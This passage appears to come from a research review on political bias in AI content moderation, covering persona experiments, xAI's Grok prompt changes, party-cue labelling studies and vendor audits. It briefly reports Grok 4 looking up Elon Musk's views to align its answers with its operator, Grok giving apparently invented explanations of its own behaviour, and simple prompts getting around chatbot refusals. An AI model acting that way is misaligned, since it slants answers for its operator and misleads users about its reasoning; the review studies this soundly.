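| Target of the attack (flagged by left / right personas) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
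|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% / 47.9% | 54.0% / 37.3% | 69.6% / 51.0% |
| Communists | 65.0% / 43.0% | 51.1% / 39.0% | 68.8% / 55.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% / 41.5% | 49.8% / 44.4% | 64.9% / 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% / 42.0% | 48.4% / 35.1% | 61.2% / 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% / 42.5% | 44.1% / 50.4% | 63.1% / 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% / 40.6% | 45.1% / 51.4% | 55.5% / 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% / 42.0% | 43.4% / 50.9% | 53.9% / 61.6% |

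Llama-3.1-8B flagged more content under left personas, whatever the target, which is mainly a shift in its threshold for flagging. The two larger models showed directional bias, flagging more of the attacks on a political side when given personas from that side.

The researchers measured these differences with odds ratios. For Llama-3.1-70B and attacks on right-wingers, the calculation is:

- odds of flagging under left personas: 0.631 / 0.369 = 1.71
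- odds of flagging under right personas: 0.759 / 0.241 = 3.15
- odds ratio: 1.71 / 3.15 = 0.54

A value below 1 means that the left personas flagged fewer posts. They flagged 63 in every 100 and the comparison group flagged 76, so the value doesn't mean that they flagged about half as many.

For attacks on left-wingers, the same model's odds ratio was 2.23. If personas changed only the model's general strictness, and this multiplied the odds equally for every target, the two ratios would be equal. Dividing 2.23 by 0.54 gives a rough measure of directional bias, about 4.1, where 1 would mean no bias. The same calculation gives 2.2 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

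In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, suggests that larger models tend to internalise ideological framings instead of smoothing them out. The two Llama models are consistent with this, but they are the only two text models from the same family. Qwen2.5-32B differs from them in more than size, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

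The prompt probably made the effect larger. It told the model to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview, and sensitivity level to hateful content", so the study partly measured how well a model can imitate a partisan on request. The personas were also extreme, and few platforms would knowingly give a moderator such instructions. All six were open models from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may respond differently. People didn't judge the same posts, so it's impossible to say whether the imitated partisans were more biased than real ones.

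The political test also can't measure wrongful removals, because it contained no harmless posts. A model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Right-wing personas may have flagged more attacks on right-wingers because they detected real abuse better, or because they would flag any criticism of the right. To distinguish between these explanations, the test would need to include polite criticism of both sides.

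### xAI's changes to Grok

The best-documented case of an operator changing a deployed model's politics is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X. The evidence concerns Grok's answers to users, not the removal of posts, but an operator could steer a moderation model with a system prompt in the same way.

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt had briefly blocked it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the change, and the company blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved, according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders could see the instruction, but they have to rely on xAI's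 account of who was responsible for it.

In May, Grok began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in answers on various topics. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the chatbot. It did not disclose what the change was or who made it, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but this is weak evidence because language models often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

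xAI changed the instructions again over the 4 July weekend. According to PolitiFact, the published prompt now told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Users inferred a renewed tilt to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported. One example was an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The wording of the instructions was public, but a few striking answers can't show how far Grok's answers had moved overall.

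Days later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update on the night of 7 July that had accidentally restored some old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reproduces a statement in which xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

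To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether its behaviour changed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed. xAI had told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. Only the first instruction had political content. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce the leanings of users in a thread, including hate speech. Telling an AI moderator to judge each comment by the tone of its thread might likewise make it more lenient towards abuse in places where abuse was normal.

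The *New York Times* tested the effect of the prompts more systematically by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had published at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Under a prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt from 6 July, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. But answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left, according to the newspaper's summary in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

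These results are good evidence that the instructions changed Grok's politics, provided that the reporters kept the underlying model the same. A version for businesses, without the editorial instructions, also gave more neutral answers. The Decoder infers that the slant was deliberate, and Musk's own remarks support this. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer then changed to low fertility rates. The leftward shifts suggest that xAI could change Grok's answers quickly but couldn't fully control the direction.

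A model can also take on its operator's politics without an explicit instruction. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Its published prompt had no instruction to do this and called for sources representing all parties, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views*. SpaceDaily reports that the news agency AFP found Grok mentioned Musk only on certain questions.

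xAI later confirmed the behaviour. In another post, Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

Search results still seemed to matter in October 2026, when researchers compared Grok 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on nearly 500 US election races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes the study, which Convovo ran with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. The researchers used the programming interfaces and told the models to name a single candidate. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. The ordinary apps refused to answer the same questions, although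 Parikh said simple prompts got around the refusals. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT.

The researchers then turned off web search for 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, chose a Republican once and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is largely in its weights, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources, which often included conservative voter guides. That is plausible, but Grok may have refused because it knew too little about local candidates.

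The researchers also found that a request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (small chunks of text) that they could neither see nor remove. These may be hidden instructions, but nobody outside xAI knows whether they concern politics.

### Instructed and trained leanings

Changing a prompt is faster than changing a model's training. Making a model lean right through training, as the partisan-text experiment on RoBERTa did on a small scale, requires finding suitable text, training on it and checking that the model still works. In July 2025, Musk complained about how little right-wing text there is, posting "The right doesn’t write very much!", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. A new system prompt needs no additional text and takes effect once installed. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times between 6 and 15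 July 2025, and on 15 July it restored a prompt, withdrawn the week before, that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

Prompts are also easier to reverse than training, because they leave the weights unchanged and deleting an instruction restores the earlier behaviour. An operator who trains a political lean into a model has to retrain it to remove the lean, or go back to an older copy and lose any other improvements made since. But removing a slanted instruction doesn't make a model neutral, because any lean from its training remains.

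An instruction that shifts a model's judgments is easiest to detect when the operator publishes the full prompt, as users' discovery of the February change showed. It is also relatively easy to detect when an outsider can run the same model with and without the instruction and compare the results. A leaning learned in training has no line of text to read or delete, so an auditor has to infer it from many decisions.

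Publishing a prompt helps less if other text also reaches the model. xAI's old instructions returned through separate code, and Grok 4 looked up Musk's views without any published instruction to do so. Palla and colleagues note that even someone who can read the prompt may struggle to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or both. They recommend a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change and the reason for it. An operator could use such a log to rerun disputed posts under the instructions in force at the time. However, Neumann and colleagues note that some volunteer moderators may not want to disclose their instructions because they fear helping people evade them.

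A political leaning that comes from instructions can also disappear before anyone measures it, while one that comes from training usually lasts as long as the model is in use, so an auditor can test for it repeatedly. The July update to Grok was live for only 16 hours, so an auditor who ran one test at a random time that week would have had less than a 10% chance of catching it.

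## People and models judging the same political texts

The studies of biased people and the studies of biased models can't be compared directly, because the people were deleting forum comments about abortion or guns while the models were flagging Reddit abuse or answering questions about elections. To learn which is more biased, researchers have to give both the same texts and instructions. Several have done so, though mostly with labelling tasks from political science rather than decisions about removal.

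### Party names on Austrian policy statements

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested whether a party's name changes how people read a text. They removed the party names from 200 statements about immigration in Austrian election manifestos, then randomly added one of four party names, or none, to each statement. For example, the "We" in "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens". Ten coders each labelled the 200 statements as positive about immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear. Because chance decided which name a coder saw, any consistent difference in labels between the versions must come from the name.

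The four parties were the Greens on the left, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP and the far-right FPÖ. Coders labelled statements more positively when the Greens' name was attached and more negatively when the FPÖ's was. The paper's abstract appears to reverse the FPÖ result, but a later re-analysis of the data confirms the direction reported here. The SPÖ and ÖVP names made no detectable difference. Coders seemed to rely on the party name when the statement was ambiguous.

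In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled all five versions of every statement, each in a new session with no record of the others. The researchers repeated this ten times and kept each model's most common label.

Party names shifted the models' labels in the same directions as people's labels. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely and the FPÖ's name made it 15.9 points less likely. But the models also responded to the names of the centrist parties. The SPÖ's name raised positive labels by 6.7 points, and the ÖVP's name lowered them slightly.

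Naming the Greens changed both Llama models' labels more than it changed the OpenAI models' labels. Naming the ÖVP made all four models except GPT-3.5 more likely to choose "negative". Even when no party was named, the OpenAI models chose "negative" more often than people or the Llama models did. The OpenAI models' labels on FPÖ statements were about 25 to 27 points more negative than people's, but this general tendency explains part of that gap.

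### Whether the models were more biased than the people

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affected the models more than the people, but this result depends heavily on the calculation. For the Greens' name, the effect on the models is 13.9 points in one calculation and 45.6 in another, compared with 22 for people.

All these figures come from ordered logistic regression, which imagines that each statement has an underlying score for how favourable it seems. The coder calls it positive if the score passes a cut-off c, and a party name shifts the score by an amount b, so that

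P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − b)).

The simpler version of the regression ignores differences between statements and gives c = 0.33 and b = 0.56 for the Greens, so the probability of a positive label rises from 42% without a party name to 56% with the Greens' name. The other version gives each statement its own starting score. For a statement with an average starting score, c = 1.78 and b = 2.19, and the probability rises from 14% to 60%.

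The 13.9 points are therefore roughly an average over all 200 statements, including many so plainly for or against immigration that no party name would change the label. The 45.6 points describe a statement close to the cut-off, where a small shift can change the label. The 22 points for people come from the second kind of regression, so it is a mistake to compare them with the 13.9 points, which would make people look more biased.

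Comparing 22 with 45.6 is better but still unreliable, because the size of b depends on how noisy the coders' scores are. If a party name shifts two coders' scores by the same amount, but one coder's scores are half as noisy, that coder's b will be twice as large. In the second regression, the Greens' b is 2.19 for the models and 1.06 for the people, about what we would expect if both were equally biased and the models' scores were half as noisy.

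The models' labels were probably less noisy. The human labels came from ten individuals with their own standards, each judging one version of a statement once, while each model's label was a majority vote over ten runs. Suppose the Greens' name raises the chance that a person calls a statement positive from 50% to 72%. If nine such people voted independently, the chance of a positive majority would rise from 50% to 92%. The effect would nearly double, from 22 percentage points to 42, even though none of the nine had become more biased.

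Voting can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models gave almost the same labels on every run and the results were similar when the researchers analysed each run separately. But a coder whose labels hardly vary between runs looks much like a panel that votes.

One way around the problem is to divide each party's coefficient by the Greens' coefficient for the same group of coders. Noise shrinks all of a group's coefficients by about the same factor, so that factor mostly cancels out.

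| Party named | People: coefficient | Models: coefficient | People: relative to Greens | Models: relative to Greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| FPÖ (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 | −0.75 | −1.26 |

The people's coefficients each have a standard error of 0.20, so the small difference for the ÖVP could easily be chance. People may have reacted to the ÖVP's name, relative to the Greens' name, about as much as the models did, and the human sample may be too small and noisy to show it. Even for the models, the ÖVP effect is only about 2 points in the simpler regression and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference for the SPÖ is less likely to be chance. The models treated its name as about half as informative as the Greens', while people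 seem to have ignored it.

The changes in individual labels show the same pattern. Of the statements GPT-4o labeled neutral without a party name, it changed 18% to positive and none to negative when the SPÖ's name was added. People changed about as many of their neutral labels to positive as to negative, which looks like ordinary inconsistency.

The evidence that models used a wider range of party names than people did is fairly good for the centre-left and weak for the centre-right. The claim that the models were more biased overall is unproven. A clearer test would compare the average change in the share of positive labels across all the statements for people and for models.

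The four models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and searches found no repeat of the experiment on newer models.

### When using a party's name is bias

Knowing a party's name can help a coder interpret an ambiguous statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise of help or a threat. If the task is to work out what the party meant, ignoring its record on immigration would make the labels worse. The name causes errors when the coder gives it too much weight or applies it to a statement that is already clear.

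The models seemed to use the party names as evidence about immigration policy, not as a reason to like or dislike a party. The differences between the parties disappeared in a second test, in which Vallejo Vera and Driggers added party names to 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects, where there was little reason to expect a particular party to be positive or negative.

The researchers also told the models to disregard the party mentioned in the statement. The effect remained, and the Greens' and SPÖ's names produced even more positive labels than under the original instructions. An operator that lets a model see users' party affiliations therefore can't assume it will ignore them when told to, at least with models of that generation.

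Inferring a post's meaning from the poster's party can be unfair even when it improves accuracy. For example, an ambiguous phrase might be hateful in 60 of 100 posts by supporters of party A and in 20 of 100 posts by supporters of party B, with nothing else in the posts to distinguish the two meanings. A moderator that ignored party would do best to leave all 200 posts up, making 80 mistakes. A moderator that used party would remove all of A's posts and none of B's, making only 60 mistakes. But it would wrongly remove all 40 harmless posts by A's supporters and none of the 80 by B's.

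That fails the separation test as badly as possible, because the decision on a harmless post would depend entirely on what other people on the same side tend to mean. Most platform rules concern what a post says and whom it attacks, so the speaker's party shouldn't count unless the rule makes it relevant. A platform usually shouldn't want a model that uses party names, though a political scientist may reasonably want one.

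Deleting party names from posts may not be enough to prevent this. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* reports that GPT-4 could identify an American politician's party from a single tweet with 93% accuracy, and that it outperformed human coders in all 11 countries studied. The party of an ordinary user is probably harder to identify, but a model might still infer it from style and subject.

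Other kinds of label have had similar effects on models. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how far four models agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics when the named author varied. On politics and international relations, attributing a statement to "a person from China" rather than giving no author lowered agreement by 24 points in DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 points in Grok 2, and 3 points in OpenAI's o3-mini.

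In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was described only as "a person" to 0% when the author was described as Chinese. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) interprets such cases as a reaction to a mismatch between the author and the opinion. It describes this as the same kind of effect found in an earlier experiment, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless sayings when they thought the sayings came from a politician in their own party.

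But if the models' ratings reflect a mismatch between a text and its author's stated group, the same label could bias models and people for different reasons. A partisan reviewer would be lenient toward allies, while such a model would rate anyone who didn't sound like their group more harshly, such as a conservative who supports abortion rights. However, Germani and Spitale had no human participants, and a model's explanation of its rating may not describe how it produced that rating.

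People can be more sensitive to labels than models are. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans news comments that contained logical fallacies and were labelled as written by a person, an AI or some combination of the two. On a five-point scale of logical soundness, participants gave the comments an average of 3.35 when they thought a person had written them and 2.53 when they thought an AI had. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label.

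These models are newer than those in the party experiment, but that may not be why their judgments were steadier. Whether a person or an AI wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, whereas a party's name suggests what an immigration policy means. Nahar and colleagues also deliberately chose politically neutral comments, so their result doesn't show that a party's name wouldn't affect newer models' judgments.

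### What agreement can and can't show

Many comparisons of people and models measure only how often they agree. The broadest recent one, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, on subjects such as gun control, negative campaigning and smoking bans. For each task, 13 models and the three researchers themselves labelled the same 100 texts under the same written instructions. The researchers were PhD students who had studied political science, but they had no training in the particular tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. In addition, 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each.

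The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Average alpha | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

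The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. Crowd workers agreed with the three researchers less than the newer models did.

The texts that were difficult for people were also difficult for the models. Nakamura and colleagues checked how often the models agreed with each of the three people, depending on whether the other two agreed. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third person on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and on 66% of those where they differed. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the people. The typical split among the 13 models was between 13–0 and 12–1 where the people were unanimous, and closer to 11–2 where they were divided.

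Clearer instructions helped the people and some of the models. For one task, which asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers sharpened the definitions and added guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several newer models reached nearly the same level, though two of the smaller models got worse.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't assume a model is wrong when it disagrees with a person. The results support this, and also suggest that vague rules cause many of the disputes that users blame on a biased moderator. But the study did not measure political bias, and a model can agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still be far more biased than any of them.

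An invented example shows how. Two people and a model judge 100 posts, of which 50 attack the left and 50 attack the right.

| | Attacks on the left flagged | Attacks on the right flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Person B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Model | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Person B disagrees with A about 20 posts, flagging ten that A would leave up and leaving up ten that A would flag, split evenly between the two sides. The model also disagrees with A about 20 posts, but it flags ten extra attacks on the left and leaves up ten attacks on the right that A would flag. If B also disagrees with A about ten of those 20 posts, the model and B disagree about 20 posts too. Every pair then agrees on 80% of the posts, and their agreement is still equal after correcting for chance because each judge flags 50 posts. Yet the model flags attacks on the left more than twice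 as often as attacks on the right, while both people flag the two equally often.

Models could still be more biased than people even though both struggle with the same texts. Political expectations have the most room to affect the label when a text is ambiguous, as the coders in the Austrian experiment showed. The models might all resolve such texts in one party's favour, for example, while people resolve them in both directions. This design also could not detect a leaning that the three coders shared with the models, because their labels would agree.

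Matching totals can mislead in the same way. In Kotte's test of small models, Zephyr labelled 43% of the tweets as hate speech, exactly the correct share. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and these errors happened to cancel out. If the missed tweets mostly attacked one party and the wrongly flagged ones mostly attacked the other, the correct total would hide a serious bias.

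An auditor can learn more from agreement broken down by party than from the average alone. In the Austrian experiment, GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged 0.55, but it was 0.68 for statements carrying the SPÖ's name and only 0.37 for those carrying the FPÖ's. An auditor can't tell from these figures whether the people or the model misread the FPÖ statements, but can see that those statements need closer examination.

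### Judging slanted news

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models with people who had scored 250 television news segments for partisanship. The scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast explained between 82% and 84% of the variation in the human scores, and those from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 explained about 75%.

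Grok did as well as the others despite its reputation for leaning right, so a model's opinions evidently needn't stop it from recognising partisanship much as people do. But a model could rank the segments almost exactly as people did and still place them all somewhat too far to the left, and a correlation would not reveal the shift. That could matter a lot for moderation, since a small shift moves some posts across the cut-off for removal.

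People and models agreed much less about the war in Gaza. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used headlines and Facebook posts from the first months of the conflict. Three researchers had labelled them as biased against Israel, against Palestine, against both or in other ways. Agreement among the researchers was 0.65 to 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. GPT-5's agreement with the human labels was only 0.34 when it had no guidelines, and considerably higher when it had definitions of the categories.

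The comparison favours the people, who followed written guidelines and met every week to settle hard cases. Banik and colleagues found that the models relied too much on the emotional tone of individual words and had trouble telling a quotation from the author's own view. A model that confuses the two might remove a journalist's report of a hateful speech along with the speech itself. If one side's supporters quoted their opponents more often, this could look like political bias even if the model didn't favour either side.

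### Hate speech labels by rater and target

Comparing how people and models judge the same hateful posts is closer to moderation. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) used 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The dataset records the raters' ideology, religion, age and other characteristics, and the group each post attacked.

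The researchers compared each group of raters with everyone else who had labelled the same posts. They measured how often the two sets of labels differed (prevalence) and how one-sided the differences were (intensity). If Christian raters and others differ on 20 of 100 posts, and the Christians see more hate in 15 of those and less in five, the prevalence is 0.2 and the intensity is (15 − 5) / 20, or 0.5. An intensity near zero means the group sees more hate than others about as often as it sees less.

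A model called Solar then repeated the whole task. For each label, it received a persona prompt with the characteristics of the person who had given that label. Among 1,950 combinations of rater group and target group, people's labels differed significantly in 900 (46%) and the model's in 65 (3.3%). In the 36 combinations where both differed, the strength of the model's bias was unrelated to the strength of the human bias (a correlation of −0.1).

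The 46% and the 3.3% don't show that people are 14 times as biased as models, because the 46% reflects differences among thousands of people and the 3.3% reflects how much one model changes when told to act as someone different. If Solar had overlooked most attacks on Christians under every persona, it would have scored zero on this measure for that target. The low figure mainly shows that personas had little effect on Solar. Civelli and colleagues got much larger effects with more extreme personas and a prompt that explicitly asked for the personas' biases.

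The study shows that a model acting as a conservative or a Christian is a poor substitute for real conservatives or Christians. A platform that runs one model under several political personas to balance its moderation might get nearly the same judgment from each. But the study can't show whether people or models favour a political side, because the dataset records the raters' ideology but not the politics of the people attacked. Solar was also a small model, and it matched the human labels only 66% of the time.

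*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that raters further to the right were more likely to label US election posts as hate speech, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.14. In the study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives rated anti-Black posts more leniently, so which side appears stricter seems to depend on what the posts are about.

Pofcher and colleagues found that different models agreed with one another about comments on LGBTQ+ news more than human raters with different politics did, although the models matched Republicans' labels less well than those of Democrats and independents. If that pattern holds for removal decisions, replacing a politically mixed group of reviewers with a model would make decisions more consistent but also shift them away from Republican standards. That shift could come from a different threshold for removal, directional bias or both.

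In a rare case, models and people produced different patterns across parties when labelling German TikTok comments. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four versions of a model-based labeller that marked comments as anti-immigrant or not. All four marked a larger share of the comments linked to the centre-right CDU/CSU (25% to 38%) than of those linked to the far-right AfD (22% to 30%). Crowd workers, who labelled 5,000 comments, marked between 19% and 26% for every party, and their share for the CDU/CSU was not higher than for the AfD.

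The models may have treated any heated discussion of migration as hostile, since CDU/CSU videos often deal with migration policy and attract both supporters and critics. Splitting the labelling question into two parts lowered the models' rates by 7 to 10 points for every party but left the order of the parties unchanged. Nobody knows the true rate for each party, so the crowd could be wrong rather than the models.

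### The missing comparison with working moderators

A search found no study that gives working moderators and current models the same political posts. The people in the experiments covered here were coders, students, crowd workers or members of the public, and many of the models are two or more years old. Most of the tasks also involved judging what a text meant or how slanted it was, and a reader can find a post extremely partisan without thinking it breaks a rule.

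Both gaps could change the result. Professional reviewers work from detailed rules and may be less biased than the lay people who deleted opposing comments in the forum experiments. Newer models may be better than GPT-4o at ignoring party names when told to, or at guessing a user's politics. The direct comparisons so far don't show whether people or AI models are less biased moderators in general. They do show that bias can vary a great deal from person to person, while a model can repeat the same bias across every text it reads.

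Users can see one kind of moderator, AI or human, as fairer even if it is not the less biased one. On Ravelry, conservatives complained of heavy bias, but Shen and colleagues judged the measured effect to be negligible. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants trusted a commenter more if they believed that a person had written the comments, with or without AI help, although all the comments had been produced in the same way. The experiment did not involve moderators, and someone who suspects that a platform's reviewers all vote for the other party might well prefer software. But the result suggests that a platform could gain trust by announcing that people review its decisions, even if the reviewers never changed one, and could lose trust by replacing biased reviewers with a more even-handed model.

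## Audits of AI moderation and fact-checking in use

Platforms can buy access to an AI moderator instead of building one. Researchers can buy access to the same products, test them on as many texts as they like and compare their judgments. They have much less access to large platforms' own systems, so most of what outsiders know about those systems comes from company figures, staff complaints and counts of accounts that disappeared.

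### The same sentences in seven systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven commercial systems on the same 1.3 million sentences. Two were "moderation endpoints" from OpenAI and Mistral, online services that score text submitted by a customer's software for hate, harassment and other categories. Another was Perspective API, the toxicity detector that Sap and colleagues compared with their raters. The other four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), which the researchers asked to rate each sentence for hate speech from 1 to 10 and judge whether it needed flagging.

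Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most also ended with incitement, from a vague call to act to a call for extermination. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference between two groups' average scores must have come from their names. About 379,000 further sentences were positive or neutral.

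The seven systems disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across systems was above 0.2. Scores varied least for attacks involving sexual orientation, gender or race, and most for attacks involving education, class or a shared interest, such as animal rights. Attacks on ideological groups scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.79 for attacks on racial groups.

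Two of the groups Fasching and Lelkes discuss in detail often come up in American political arguments. Six of the systems scored attacks on these groups as follows:

| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
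| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

All six scored attacks on Christians higher than attacks on "woke people". Platforms' hate speech rules usually protect religion and often don't protect political opinions, so a system that applied such a rule faithfully would produce the same pattern. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show a bias towards the right, even if most Christians are assumed to be conservative. Such a rule may be why OpenAI's endpoint gave the second-highest score for attacks on Christians and the lowest for attacks on "woke people".

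The 125 groups also included much closer counterparts, such as Democrats and Republicans, or liberals and conservatives. Fasching and Lelkes don't discuss how the scores for these pairs compared, so their findings don't show whether any system favours a party. Insults would be harder to pair than neutral names. The list has "libtards" for the left and "cuckservatives" for the right, but people further to the right often use the second word against moderate conservatives.

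The systems disagreed even more sharply on the positive sentences. Most gave them average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective API averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored sentences praising white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them at 0.03 or less. Mistral's endpoint gave praise of "alt-right members" 0.957, and GPT-4o gave it 0.000. Either score is defensible, because some platforms ban praise for hate groups and others ban only attacks.

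Mistral's endpoint also scored praise of Republicans above 0.1 on average. It did the same with praise of blind people and white-collar workers, so general oversensitivity is a more likely cause than bias against Republicans.

### What disagreement between vendors can reveal

The two endpoints appear to turn scores into decisions by flagging everything above a fixed cut-off, 0.629 for Mistral's and about 0.40 for OpenAI's. For the general models, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which each model became more likely than not to flag a sentence, and found that it varied with the group being attacked. Mistral Large flagged attacks on Christians and "woke people" from about 0.4 but attacks on Asians only from about 0.5. A fixed cut-off avoids this inconsistency, but the researchers point out that it doesn't remove bias, because the scores themselves can be biased.

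The scores also measure different things. An endpoint's score indicates confidence that a text is prohibited, a general model's rating indicates how severe the hate is, and Perspective's score concerns toxicity. A 0.5 may therefore mean different things in different systems, and part of the reported disagreement may result only from comparing different measures.

The systems' yes-or-no decisions also differed, so the disagreement isn't only about units. Prompt wording doesn't explain it either. The researchers tried ten prompts, some with a definition of hate speech and some without, on 1,000 sentences, and each general model agreed almost perfectly with itself (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9). A platform that switched vendors could therefore change which posts it removes while keeping the same written rules, and users might never learn of the switch. According to the Annenberg School for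 Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, platforms such as Facebook and X don't make clear which models they use, though Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that they are using or considering these systems or similar ones.

None of this shows that a particular vendor is biased. Suppose vendor A flags 90% of attacks on the left and vendor B flags 50% of the same attacks. This 40-percentage-point gap could arise in at least three situations, which differ in how the vendors treat attacks on the right.

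| Situation | A flags (left / right attacked) | B flags (left / right attacked) |
|---|---|---|
| A is stricter, neither is biased | 90% / 90% | 50% / 50% |
| Only A is biased | 90% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Only B is biased | 90% / 90% | 50% / 80% |

An auditor has to compare how each vendor treats the two political sides before comparing the vendors with each other, because two vendors that share a bias can agree perfectly.

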